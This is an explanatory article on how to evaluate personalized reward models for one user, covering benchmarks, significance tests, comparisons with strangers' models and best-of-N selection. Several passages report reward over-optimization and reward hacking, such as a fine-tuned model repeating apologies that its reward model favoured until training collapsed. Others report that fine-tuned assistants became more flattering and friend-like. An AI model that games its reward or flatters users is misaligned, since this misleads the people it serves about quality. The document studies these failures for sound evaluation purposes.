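*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, shows how a leaderboard built from pooled votes can hide serious disagreement. In its example, 60% of one population rank six models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A second population has ten equal groups with varied rankings, but each group's favourite is a, b or c. For every pair of models, the vote splits the same way in both populations, so Bradley-Terry produces the same ranking for both, with a, b and c at the top. Everyone in the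 second population has their favourite among these three, but 40% of the first population rank them as the bottom three.

Haghtalab and colleagues also simulated users from real Arena votes, grouped by kind of prompt. In some of these simulations, more than a fifth of users preferred a single model ranked outside the top five to all of the top five. The simulation assumes that each user's choices are perfectly consistent, so it shows what a leaderboard would hide if these differences were real but doesn't measure how much real users differ.

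### A benchmark with rubrics in place of the user

Testing reward models is closer to what Ana needs than ranking chatbots. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 2,830 pairs of responses, each pair for a different user. The questions come from an existing dataset, which also contains each user's earlier posts and a rubric, a short list of points the user would want an answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair. It was told to include the rubric's points in the "chosen" response and avoid them in the "rejected" one.

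Five annotators then rated the responses, and a final checker sent faulty ones back for rewriting. On a scale of 1 to 5, the chosen responses averaged about 4.9 for how well they met the rubric, and the rejected ones about 1.5. As in Pref-LaMP, no user compared the two responses, so the "right" answer is the one that fits a list of needs attributed to the user.

The best score in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, again by Gemini 3 Flash. This is not a fair yardstick for Ana's 72%, because in the default test the reward models receive only the question and the responses, with no information about the user. The score therefore measures how often a general idea of a good answer happens to match the rubric, which is also how Ma and colleagues explain the above-chance results.

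One of their examples shows how much personal fit can overlap with general helpfulness. A doctoral student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The rubric includes communication with the supervisor. The chosen response recommends an open conversation with her, while the rejected one suggests ways to make the research more interesting but never says whether to tell her. Most readers would probably prefer the chosen response no matter who asked. Rejected responses also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for general helpfulness, so the two kinds of response differ in more than personal fit.

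When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. They attribute the gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that the models can't infer. But the response pairs were made from the same rubric, so the high score mainly confirms that the responses differ as intended. Unlike Ana's consistency ceiling, it doesn't depend on how often a person repeats a choice. Real users might pick the "rejected" response fairly often, or change their minds a week later.

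The benchmark has only one question per user, so each user's score is either 0% or 100%, which can't establish a method's accuracy for any individual. The benchmark also can't fairly test methods that learn from a person's past comparisons. Ma and colleagues had to adapt several of these, training them on Chatbot Arena data and adding a summary of the user where possible. Their version of *SynthesizeMe* scored 58–62% with the larger of two underlying language models and 66–70% with the smaller one. Ana can't tell from either result how the original method would do with 110 of her own comparisons.

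The researchers also tested whether reward models that score higher on the benchmark lead to better responses. They used each of six reward models to steer a small language model, first by picking the best of 16 responses and then by training the language model on the reward model's scores. Another language model graded the results against the rubrics. The rank correlation between benchmark score and final quality was 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer an assistant, partly because two older benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

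Six models are too few to support that. A random ordering would reach a correlation of 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score, about 54%, produced the second-best responses in both tests. Without that model, the correlations rise to 0.70 and 0.90, so the benchmark may predict quality well with one exception, or hardly at all. Ma and colleagues point out that they measured each model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs and know it to within about 3 points, but that precision doesn't make up for having only six models.

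Personalized RewardBench is a good measure of whether a reward model can tell which of two fluent responses meets a particular list of needs. Rewording all the responses changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, so the models weren't relying on particular phrases. The benchmark is also useful for studying how to use a person's history. Adding a user's old posts directly to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a separately trained model first turned the posts into a list of likely needs. If Ana's developer plans to put her old letters into a prompt, this result is a good reason to try summarizing the letters first.

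### Questions to ask before applying a benchmark to one person

Ana can put these questions to any benchmark that she or her developer wants to rely on:

- Who decided which response was right? The best answer is the users themselves, judging responses to their own requests. If it was an annotator, a rubric or a language model, the score measures agreement with that substitute.
- How many judgments did each person give, and did they repeat any? Without repeats, nobody knows the ceiling. An average of 65% could be poor, or close to the best possible for people who often change their minds.
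- What did the model know about each person? The useful figure is the difference in accuracy with and without that information, on the same comparisons.
- For how many people was the better method better, after allowing for chance? If the benchmark gives only an average, Ana can't tell how likely the method is to suit her.
- Did the same people judge both methods? McManus and colleagues recall an experiment in which separate groups rated how large a number was. The group that saw 9 gave it a higher rating than the other group gave 221, presumably because each had different numbers in mind for comparison. Ratings of two assistants by two different groups can mislead in the same way.
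- How similar are the people and tasks to hers? A method that works for strangers' questions about hobbies may not work for payment reminders.
- Did anyone check that higher scores led to better responses, and with how many reward models?

A benchmark that does badly on these questions can still help the developer choose two or three methods to try. The developer can then choose between them by cross-validating on Ana's 110 fitting comparisons.

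## Comparing the personal model with a general one and with other people's

Ana's model agrees with her on 36 of 50 test items, but a model with no information about her might do almost as well. Most people prefer a letter that states the right amount to one that doesn't, and any competent model will get such items right. Dong and colleagues measured how much annotators' preferences overlap in TL;DR by comparing the majority's choices with those of the five annotators who had judged the most summaries. The majority agreed with each of the five between 81% and 87% of the time. These figures are probably a little too high if each majority includes the annotator's own vote.

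Personality researchers have the same problem. Someone who guesses a stranger's traits can seem perceptive just by describing the average person, because most people resemble the average. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* therefore separates normative accuracy, which comes from knowing what people are usually like, from distinctive accuracy, which comes from knowing how this person differs. *Who Did I Swipe On?* isolates the distinctive part by subtracting the sample's average rating on each trait from the person's own ratings.

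Ana can similarly compare her model with a general one to see whether personalization improved the predictions, and with models fitted to other people to see whether the improvement is specific to her.

### Testing against a general model on the same items

The general model agrees with Ana on 28 of the 50 items, or 56%. The two models' results overlap like this:

| | General model right | General model wrong | Total |
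|---|---|---|---|
| Personal model right | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Personal model wrong | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 28 | 22 | 50 |

The 34 items that both models got right or both got wrong can't show which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 16. If the models were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favour one model as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

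p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 65,536 = 0.077

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 heads in 16 tosses, and 65,536 is the number of possible sequences. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would occur about one time in 13. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so Ana has not yet established the 16-point gain.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider this exact version too strict. In 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, its false-positive rate never exceeded 3.7%, although the test allows 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. That gives Ana 0.077 − 0.028 = 0.049, just under the 0.05 threshold. She should choose the version before seeing the counts, since here the choice determines whether the result is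 significant. The 95% interval for the gain, which runs from about 0 to 31 points, is more informative than either p-value.

Both versions also assume that items are independent, but Ana's 50 come from ten client matters. If the personal model's advantage has a correlation of 0.2 within a matter, the p-value rises to about 0.14. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar effect among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of over 12,000 questions. The benchmark was too small to reliably separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs, or six once the questions were grouped by subject.

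To plan a larger test, let d be the share of items on which the models differ and g the gain in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% threshold, Ana needs about

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

With d = 0.32 and g = 0.16, that is about 90 test items. The exact test needs a little over 100, and clustering could raise the number further unless the new items come from new matters.

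But the 16-point gain may be a lucky result. If the real gain is 8 points and the models still differ on 32% of items, Ana would need about 385 items. Kotawala distinguishes between describing a finished test, which uses the observed gap, and planning a new one, which uses a gap chosen in advance. Ana should therefore decide what gain would make a personal model worth the trouble and plan her test to detect a gain of that size.

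She should also be careful with power calculators designed for two separate groups. A common shortcut is to multiply the sample size they give by one minus the correlation between the two models' results. Kotawala shows that with three widely used formulas and tools, this gives about half the number of items needed. Ana would get 46 items and wrongly conclude that her 50 were enough.

### Choosing a fair general model

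A weak baseline makes personalization look better than it is. On the Community Alignment dataset, Eldagla and colleagues' method was 3 points more accurate than the ready-made reward model it built on. The personal weights gave no reliable improvement, so the gain came from learning what the dataset's users had in common. Ana's model could likewise outperform a general model just by learning what makes a good payment reminder. A fairer comparison would be with a general model fitted to many other people's business letters.

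Ana's own model with her information removed is also a weak baseline. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort news articles into categories using six of the user's earlier articles. Hiding those articles from the trained model lowered its accuracy by 4.8 points. But a model trained without any history was only 2.3 points less accurate than the original model with its history, because it had learned to classify articles without that information.

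### Testing against strangers' models

For the second comparison, the developer fits models to 19 other people by the same method, with 110 comparisons each, and has all 20 models predict Ana's test choices. If Ana's model contains nothing specific to her, it is as likely as any other to come first, so chance alone would put it there one time in 20. In general,

p = (1 + number of strangers' models that score at least as high as hers) / (1 + number of strangers)

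First place gives p = 0.05 and second place gives 0.10. A tie counts against her. With only nine strangers, even first place would give 0.10.

If Ana's model doesn't come first on a 50-item test, that proves little. Suppose the strangers' models have an average true accuracy of 60% on her choices, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and hers has 72%. At least one of the 19 strangers' models will often outscore hers by chance, so hers would come first in well under half of such tests. She should report the gap between her model and the strangers' average as well as the rank.

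Eldagla and colleagues ran this kind of comparison across whole datasets, scoring each person's held-back choices with that person's own model and with a randomly chosen other person's. For simulated users with strong, conflicting preferences, the person's own model was 40 points more accurate. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis* found that a general model outperformed every personal one on PRISM.

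Too little data per person could explain a finding that personal models bring no benefit, so Eldagla and colleagues planted artificial preferences in PRISM's data, giving two groups of users opposite tastes. With 15 comparisons per person, the personal models reached 88% and a single model for everyone reached 57%. The method can therefore detect a strong personal preference from that amount of data. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss weaker preferences, or ones that its representation of the text doesn't capture. On Community Alignment, personal weights brought no gain even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each.

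Testing other people's models on a user's comparisons can also expose errors that an accuracy score hides. The published code for *LoRe* stored chosen responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. The model could tell them apart by punctuation and scored about 98% on held-back comparisons. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, it scored about 59%. A stranger's model would have learned to use the same punctuation and scored just as high, which would have shown that the 98% had nothing to do with the user.

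### Strangers who write about the same things

A random stranger differs from Ana in topics as well as taste. If the 19 others asked chatbots about hobbies, her model might come first only because it had seen payment reminders. Romanova and colleagues show how much this can matter. They replaced each user's history with increasingly similar ones:

| History given to the model | Accuracy | Shortfall from the user's own history |
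|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Other people's articles, matched by category and text | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| None, with a model trained to work without it | 77.1% | 2.3 points |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |

The model did worse with a random user's history than with none, so most of the 10.1-point gap reflects harm from irrelevant articles. When the researchers supplied only category labels, without text, replacing the user's own labels with a random user's reproduced 86% of that gap. For users the model had not seen in training, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's shrank to 0.65 points (interval −1.1 to 2.2). Sorting news probably depends more on topic than choosing between letters does, so the problem may be smaller for Ana.

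*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects a user's past records to put in a prompt. A record may help only because it is a good example for anyone. To check, the researchers swap it for other users' records that match it in task, content, length and, where available, date. They never match on what the user did in response. Ana's developer should likewise look for people who judge similar letters, whatever they choose. Matching on choices would select people with Ana's taste, and her model then wouldn't be expected to beat theirs.

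The comparison is cleanest if the 19 others judge Ana's own 110 fitting pairs, because the topics are then identical. This would take them about 35 hours in total, and someone would first have to remove her clients' details.

Liu and colleagues also give a record no credit for being personal unless the complete set of records improves on having none. Otherwise, a harmful set could look good because the replacements were even worse. Ana needs both comparisons for the same reason:

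| Beats the general model? | Beats the strangers' models? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model has learned something about Ana |
| Yes | No | It has learned what suits this kind of letter |
| No | Yes | It has learned something about her, but is worse overall |
| No | No | Nothing shows that personalization helped |

A similar check applies to people or models that judge on a user's behalf. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), evaluators who couldn't see the user's profile preferred the unpersonalized response in 62.5% of comparisons. That share fell to 54.8% when they saw the true profile. Using a scrambled profile instead removed 57% of the shift, so the other 43% didn't depend on the profile belonging to the right user.

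### Matching descriptions to their owners

The method of derangements, which can check whether a list of complaints is recognizably Ana's, also works for her model, with someone who knows her as the judge. Suppose Ana and five colleagues all have personal models:

1. The developer has the six models choose from the same ten pairs of letters, which none of the six people has judged.
2. A program labels the six sets of choices A to F in random order.
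3. Someone who knows all six people, but has not seen the choices, assigns each set to a different person.
4. The developer counts the correct matches and looks up the chance of getting at least that many by guessing.

Evans and colleagues give the probabilities for four to six people:

| Correct matches | Four people | Five people | Six people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | – | 0.1% |
| 5 | – | 0.8% | Impossible |
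| 4 | 4.2% | Impossible | 2.2% |
| 3 | Impossible | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 25.8% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 63.3% | 63.2% |

(A judge can't get all but one right, because the last description has only one place left to go.)

A judge who guesses has less than a 5% chance of getting four or more matches right, however many people there are. With n people, each guess has a 1 in n chance of being right, so the judge averages one correct match regardless of group size. The chance of four or more is highest with four people and settles at about 1.9% in large groups.

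Evans and colleagues recount a 2005 paper by Walters in which a therapist matched all 19 clients in a drug treatment programme to maps of their beliefs. They also describe researchers who misused the method by counting a violent incident as matching a patient's original offence if at least four of 86 descriptors agreed, which could easily happen by chance. The threshold of four applies only when a judge assigns each description to a different owner.

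The matching is worthless if the judge can recognize people by irrelevant clues. The developer should remove names, clients, job titles, places and any unusual phrases the person is known for from a written profile. All profiles should have the same length and layout, since someone who supplied more comparisons might otherwise get a longer profile. Having every model choose from the same letters avoids most of these clues. Afterwards, the developer should ask the judge what helped them make the match, as Walters did with the therapist. If the answer is "only Ana deals with builders", the match is no evidence about her taste.

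A good result applies only to that judge and that set of descriptions. It may not even apply to Ana, because the judge could match four of the six descriptions correctly and still get hers wrong. A judge who guessed would have a 1 in 6 chance of matching hers. A second judge adds less evidence than it seems, since two colleagues who share a mistaken idea of Ana could both pick her description by luck.

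Ana can take part by trying to pick her own description out of 20, which she would do by chance one time in 20. This is a better check than asking her "Is this you?", because Wu's participants readily accepted choices they had not made. She should use written profiles, because looking for the set of choices closest to her own would only repeat the strangers' test with ten new items.

### What personal models gain and lose

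Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets, of which only TL;DR contains human judgments. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for the users. P-SOUPS has simulated users with deliberately opposed preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. With the largest training sets, four of the methods had these accuracies:

| Method | Personal-LLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
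|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made general model | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| One model trained on everyone's choices | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| A separate model for each person | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| A shared model with learned information about each user | 88% | 68% | 86% |

Separate models were a strong baseline where users disagreed a lot, though the shared model with user information did 2 to 6 points better. But on the human data, the ready-made general model beat the separate models, which reached only 56% with 1,000 training samples. Ana has 110 comparisons, so she can't assume that a personal model will do better than a general one.

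The paper defines the room for personalization as the gap between a general model's accuracy and the person's own consistency. For Ana, the general model's accuracy is 56% and the ceiling is between 80% and 88.7%, which leaves a gap of 24 to 33 points. Her model's gain of 16 points would close roughly half to two thirds of it. Dong and colleagues attribute the small gains on TL;DR to the annotators' high agreement. But the best model reached only 68%, while the majority's choices achieved 81% to 87%, so the model was still missing much of what the annotators had in common.

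They then looked for side effects. They took the ready-made model, trained it further on each user's preferences, and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety that doesn't vary by user. The last row shows what happened to safety when they trained one model on everyone's choices instead:

| Accuracy before and after training | Personal-LLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
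| User's own preferences | 62% → 77% | 65% → 65% | 51% → 66% |
| Safety | 92% → 88% | 92% → 93% | 92% → 82% |
| Reasoning | 84% → 83% | 84% → 84% | 84% → 77% |
| Ordinary chat | 96% → 94% | 96% → 97% | 96% → 76% |
| Safety, one model for everyone | 92% → 83% | 92% → 87% | 92% → 70% |

Dong and colleagues call these losses a "personalization tax". The name is misleading, because training one model for everyone reduced safety more than personalization did on all three datasets. Further training on a narrow set of preferences seems to weaken what a model learned earlier, whether or not those preferences belong to one person.

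### When a closer fit lowers a shared standard

Suppose further training raises the model's agreement with Ana from 28 items to 36 but lowers its score on a general safety test from 92% to 82%. Whether this makes it a worse model for her depends on which safety test items it now gets wrong.

Some disagreements between the personal model and a general one may concern taste. If a benchmark rewards warm letters and Ana likes curt ones, a model that matches her preferences will score lower. Other disagreements may concern facts or reasoning, where her preferences can't make a wrong answer right. A model that scores a letter with the wrong amount owed above a correct one has also failed by Ana's own standard, since she would reject that letter once she checked it.

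Harm to other people is harder to settle. Ana might prefer a reminder that threatens a client with something illegal, and a model that ranks it first would predict her preference correctly. But the client bears the consequences, so Ana's authority over her own taste doesn't make the reminder acceptable. The developer has to set some limits that don't depend on how well the model fits her.

One objection is that shared benchmarks also reflect the majority's taste, so protecting the score would pull Ana's model back towards the average. This is a good reason to read the items on which the model changed its answer instead of relying on the total score. With 200 safety items, a fall of 10 percentage points means at least 20 changed answers to read, which takes an hour or two.

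The developer can then keep the two standards separate. A general check rejects letters with false amounts or illegal threats, and the personal model chooses among the rest. This protects clients better than averaging the two scores, where a high enough personal score could outweigh a threat. But the check can miss threats, and if the personal model rewards them, it will tend to choose the most threatening letter that passes. Ana should also be able to see what the check rejects, so she can object when it blocks a letter only for being curt.

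## Testing what the assistant does under the personal reward model

Ana has so far tested her model on letters that already existed. In use, the model has to steer an assistant that writes new ones, and some of these may be unlike anything she has judged. Developers usually steer an assistant in one of three ways:

- In best-of-N selection, the assistant writes N responses to the same request and delivers the one with the highest score.
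- In reward-guided decoding, the reward model intervenes while the assistant writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the program takes the likeliest next tokens, calculates log-probability + λ × reward for each, and keeps the token with the highest total. The weight λ sets how much the reward counts.
- In fine-tuning, the developer trains the assistant itself to produce responses that score higher.

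*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, by Rezk, Pan and colleagues, studies guided decoding because fine-tuning for every user costs too much and best-of-N is too slow. Ana sends only a few letters a day and can wait for 16 drafts, so best-of-N would suit her.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose a model's score for each draft is Ana's true opinion of it plus a random error, and that the two vary equally from draft to draft. This model would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, about as well as Ana's does. But a draft with the highest of 16 scores probably owes part of its lead to a lucky error. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the averages are as follows, in standard deviations of Ana's opinion:

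| Drafts | Model's score for its pick | Ana's true opinion of the pick | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

Only half of the apparent gain is real. More drafts still help here, though less than the scores suggest.

The true quality can also fall, because a reward model's errors aren't always random. If Ana chose the shorter letter in most of the pairs used to fit her model, the model may give its highest score to a five-word letter she would never send. Her data contained no such letter, so nothing corrected the model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies, and the language model being fine-tuned kept producing them until training collapsed.

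This is over-optimization, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully. Human judgments were too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for the person. It labelled comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized against the small models and checked the results with the large one. For best-of-N, the true score followed

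true score = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Here d measures how far the selected responses are from the assistant's ordinary ones, α is the initial benefit, and β is the damage from going further. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising. For 4, 16 and 64 drafts, d is 0.80, 1.35 and 1.78, so best-of-N moves away from ordinary responses slowly. Fine-tuning can move much further because each training step starts where the last one ended.

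How far it is safe to optimize against the reward model depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in the person's place, and used to select from up to 8,192 responses. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If this held at Ana's scale, going from 110 comparisons to 1,100 would raise the achievable gain by only about 22%. The paper also derives that d² should grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so only a little optimization is safe with a small dataset.

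Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Ana's model can do better because it builds on other people's data, but its personal part is learned from only 110 quick choices. Cai and colleagues warn that a reward learned from one user's limited and possibly narrow feedback is especially open to shortcuts. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it fits the other evidence. Ana's developer should start with 16 drafts and avoid fine-tuning.

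### From ranking to writing

A reward model that ranks finished letters well may be poor at guiding unfinished ones, since half a letter may give little sign of how it will end. Rezk and colleagues therefore define policy accuracy as the share of held-back pairs in which the response the person chose gets the higher total score. They calculate each total by adding up, token by token, the scores that guided decoding uses. This tests the reward model and the language model together, but only on existing responses.

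The study compared personalization methods on new users from three datasets, using the methods to guide language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The Kendall correlation in the last row measures how similarly the two kinds of accuracy rank the methods.

| | TLDR | PRISM | Pref-LaMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 31 | 139 | 126 |
| Accuracy of the best personal reward model | 87.0% | 74.3% | 85.0% |
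| Accuracy of the best general reward model | 73.7% | 77.9% | 85.0% |
| Kendall correlation with policy accuracy | 0.08 to 0.31 | 0.17 to 0.29 | – |

The TLDR correlations are uncertain because they cover only eight methods, so individual cases are better evidence. One simple method, which gives each user a small network, had a reward model that was 78% accurate. When that reward model guided the language model, policy accuracy was 53%, lower than the 62% to 65% the language model achieved without any reward. Length may explain part of the drop, because the formulas average the unguided score over a response's length but sum the guided one, which penalizes long responses. *LoRe* did well on both measures, with 83% reward model accuracy and 81% policy accuracy. The most accurate reward model, at 87%, could not guide decoding because of how it was built.

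The general model's lead on PRISM was measured on only one comparison per person. The lead narrowed when all the newcomers' test comparisons were counted, with the general model scoring 64.5% and the best personal model 62.7%.

Pref-LaMP allows a more direct test. Each researcher's own title for a paper is on record, so Rezk and colleagues could have the assistant write a new title from the abstract and compare the two. They used ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100:

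| How the assistant wrote the title | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Guided by a general reward model (85.0% accurate) | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Guided by *LoRe* (65.6% accurate) | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Random examples of the person's choices in the prompt | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
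| Examples from similar papers in the prompt | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

Two reward models whose accuracy differed by 19 points led to practically the same titles. Across methods, ROUGE-1 correlated slightly negatively with both kinds of accuracy. Rezk and colleagues conclude that no existing measure predicts the quality of what an assistant writes.

A simpler explanation for the matching rows may be that the reward had almost no influence on the words. *LoRe*'s accuracy varied by about 8 points between training runs, but its ROUGE-1 score varied by only 0.03. The researchers had chosen λ partly for fluent text that matched the real titles, which could favour a weight too small to change much. In that case, the result shows that guided decoding made little use of the reward models, but it is weaker evidence about best-of-N, which selects outputs by their reward ranking alone. The best-of-16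 test by Ma and colleagues covered too few reward models to settle the question for best-of-N.

Putting examples in the prompt worked better than any reward-guided method for the two larger language models. This is useful for Ana because she can easily show the assistant a few letters she has sent.

But Pref-LaMP tests a narrow kind of alignment. As with Ana's letters, a good title can share few words with the original, and most of a title's words come from the paper's subject. Researchers tend to write several papers on one subject, so an example from a similar paper may supply the right technical terms without showing the researcher's taste. Examples from strangers who work on the same subject would help separate taste from terminology. Co-authors or editors may also have chosen the original title, and nobody asked the researchers which of the new titles they would use.

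When people do the judging, prompting can come out worse. Kirk and colleagues showed the returning PRISM participants four responses to each opening message, without saying which model wrote which, and asked for their favourite:

| Model | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings, with a learned part for the person | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% |
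| Prompted with the person's demographics, with or without a summary of their preferences | 17.7% |

The prompts described the person instead of showing examples, so this doesn't contradict the result on titles. The prompted models also wrote the shortest responses, and each additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by about 1.57. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly less likely than the ordinary model to be the favourite.

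Fine-tuning also made the models more flattering and more likely to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more flattery and more friend-like behavior, even when the conversations were equally long. A personal reward model can learn the same weakness for these behaviors from Ana's choices, and the assistant may then score higher for them on a test that also relies on her choices.

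### When the scores rise and the letters don't improve

If the reward model graded the new letters, its own mistakes would affect the grades, though this would take much less effort than other ways of grading. Rezk and colleagues had each reward model compare the titles it had guided with unguided ones. With a general method called GenARM, the reward model scored the guided titles higher 99.8% of the time at 7 billion parameters, although they matched the real titles slightly less well than the unguided ones.

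Wu shows how little a reward model's own scores can reveal. In a second experiment, Wu took 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some of them at random. Wu trained reward models of two sizes on the result and tested them on 8,552 untouched comparisons. The reward margin, which is the average lead of the chosen response over the rejected one, halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The smaller model's accuracy hardly changed until the labels were close to random:

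| Labels swapped | Fall in pairwise accuracy | Pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

A smaller margin isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose people prefer one response 90% of the time. If a random 20% of the labels are swapped, that response will appear to win only 74% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry margin that fits these choices falls from 2.2 to 1.05. A model that learns the smaller margin has correctly become less confident, and best-of-N would still pick the same response.

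The changed rankings are more worrying, so Wu tested selection too. An assistant wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, each reward model scored them, and the clean model graded each reward model's highest-scoring response. Selection helped less as more labels were wrong, and it didn't help at all when 50% were wrong. Yet the highest score from every reward model, including the one trained on random labels, kept rising with the number of responses. This has to happen because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of 4, whatever the scores measure.

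Wu argues that standard accuracy can't detect this damage. The argument holds at 10% or 20%, and even more so for Ana, since the 2.5-point fall at 20% is about one item in her test of 50. It is too strong at 50%, the most striking case, because accuracy had dropped to chance and any test would have shown it. The grader was also another reward model, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have thought of the picks.

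Ana's own choices contain errors of this kind. If her items are all equally hard, about 11% of her considered choices differ from her settled preference, and her quick choices are probably worse. Wu's models had so many comparisons that random errors could largely cancel out, but Ana's errors will cancel out less because she has only 110 comparisons. Her errors also tend to fall on close pairs. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal nearly disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Ana would get only some of her close pairs wrong, so the damage to her model should be smaller than when Wu swapped the closest pairs.

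### The fresh-response test

The remaining test is to have the assistant write new letters and ask Ana what she thinks of them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) did this kind of test with 28 volunteers. Each made 30 comparisons without knowing that the first 15 would teach the system their preferences and the last 15 would test it. In the test, one answer came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other was a version of that answer adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers chose the adapted version 67% of the time (95% interval, 57% to 77%). Some of that preference might have remained even if the answers had been adapted to someone else.

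Ana can avoid that problem by having both letters come from the same set of drafts:

1. The developer collects 40 ordinary requests at random from client matters that played no part in the fitting. Ana adds ten that are rare or have high stakes, such as a reply to a client who threatens to sue or a reminder to someone recently bereaved.
2. For each request, the assistant writes 16 drafts, with a few of Ana's earlier letters in the prompt.
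3. The personal model picks one draft and the general reward model picks another. If they pick the same one, the developer records a tie and, for an ordinary request, draws a replacement.
4. A program shows the two letters in random order without their scores. Nobody who knows the sources is in the room.
5. Ana answers the question she fixed at the start, "Which of these two letters would I send?", and marks any letter she would refuse to send. A win over a worse letter doesn't make a letter acceptable.
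6. The developer reveals the sources only after the last choice.

At four minutes each, the 50 comparisons take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the personal model wins 27 of the 40 ordinary ones, the result is significant (p = 0.04), with an interval from 52% to 80%. But a model that truly wins 67% of the time has only about an even chance of reaching 27, so a score of 24 or 25 wouldn't prove that personalization had failed. If the two models tie on half of all requests, Ana will notice a difference in only the other half.

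She should look at the ten special requests separately. They can reveal a serious fault, such as a threat that the general safety check missed, but they can't show that such faults are rare. Even if all ten letters are acceptable, the true failure rate on such requests could be as high as 26%.

The developer should also compare the lengths of the winning and losing letters, and check the winners for flattery and for promises Ana didn't authorize. Asking her which letter feels more personal wouldn't help much. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the response people thought was personalized was also their favourite 79% of the time, so Ana's answer may mostly reflect which letter she liked.

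### Finding out how much selection is too much

A second test shows whether 16 drafts is a sensible number. For 20 of the requests, the assistant writes 64 drafts, and the personal model picks the best of the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. Some picks will coincide, leaving about 65 different letters. Ana rates each from 1 (would never send) to 7 (would send as it is), in random order and without knowing how many drafts it beat. This takes a little over two hours. The results might look like this, with the model's scores in standard deviations:

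| Drafts | Model's average score for its pick | Ana's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 4.4 |

The middle column would look much the same for a useless model, so only Ana's ratings show whether this one is useful. From 1 draft to 16, her ratings rose by about 0.56 for each point of score. At that rate, the picks from 64 drafts should have averaged 5.3, but they averaged 4.4. With 20 requests, chance could easily move the difference between two rows by 0.3 points, so the fall from 5.0 to 4.4 suggests a real decline but doesn't prove one, though it is still a good reason to stay at 16 drafts.

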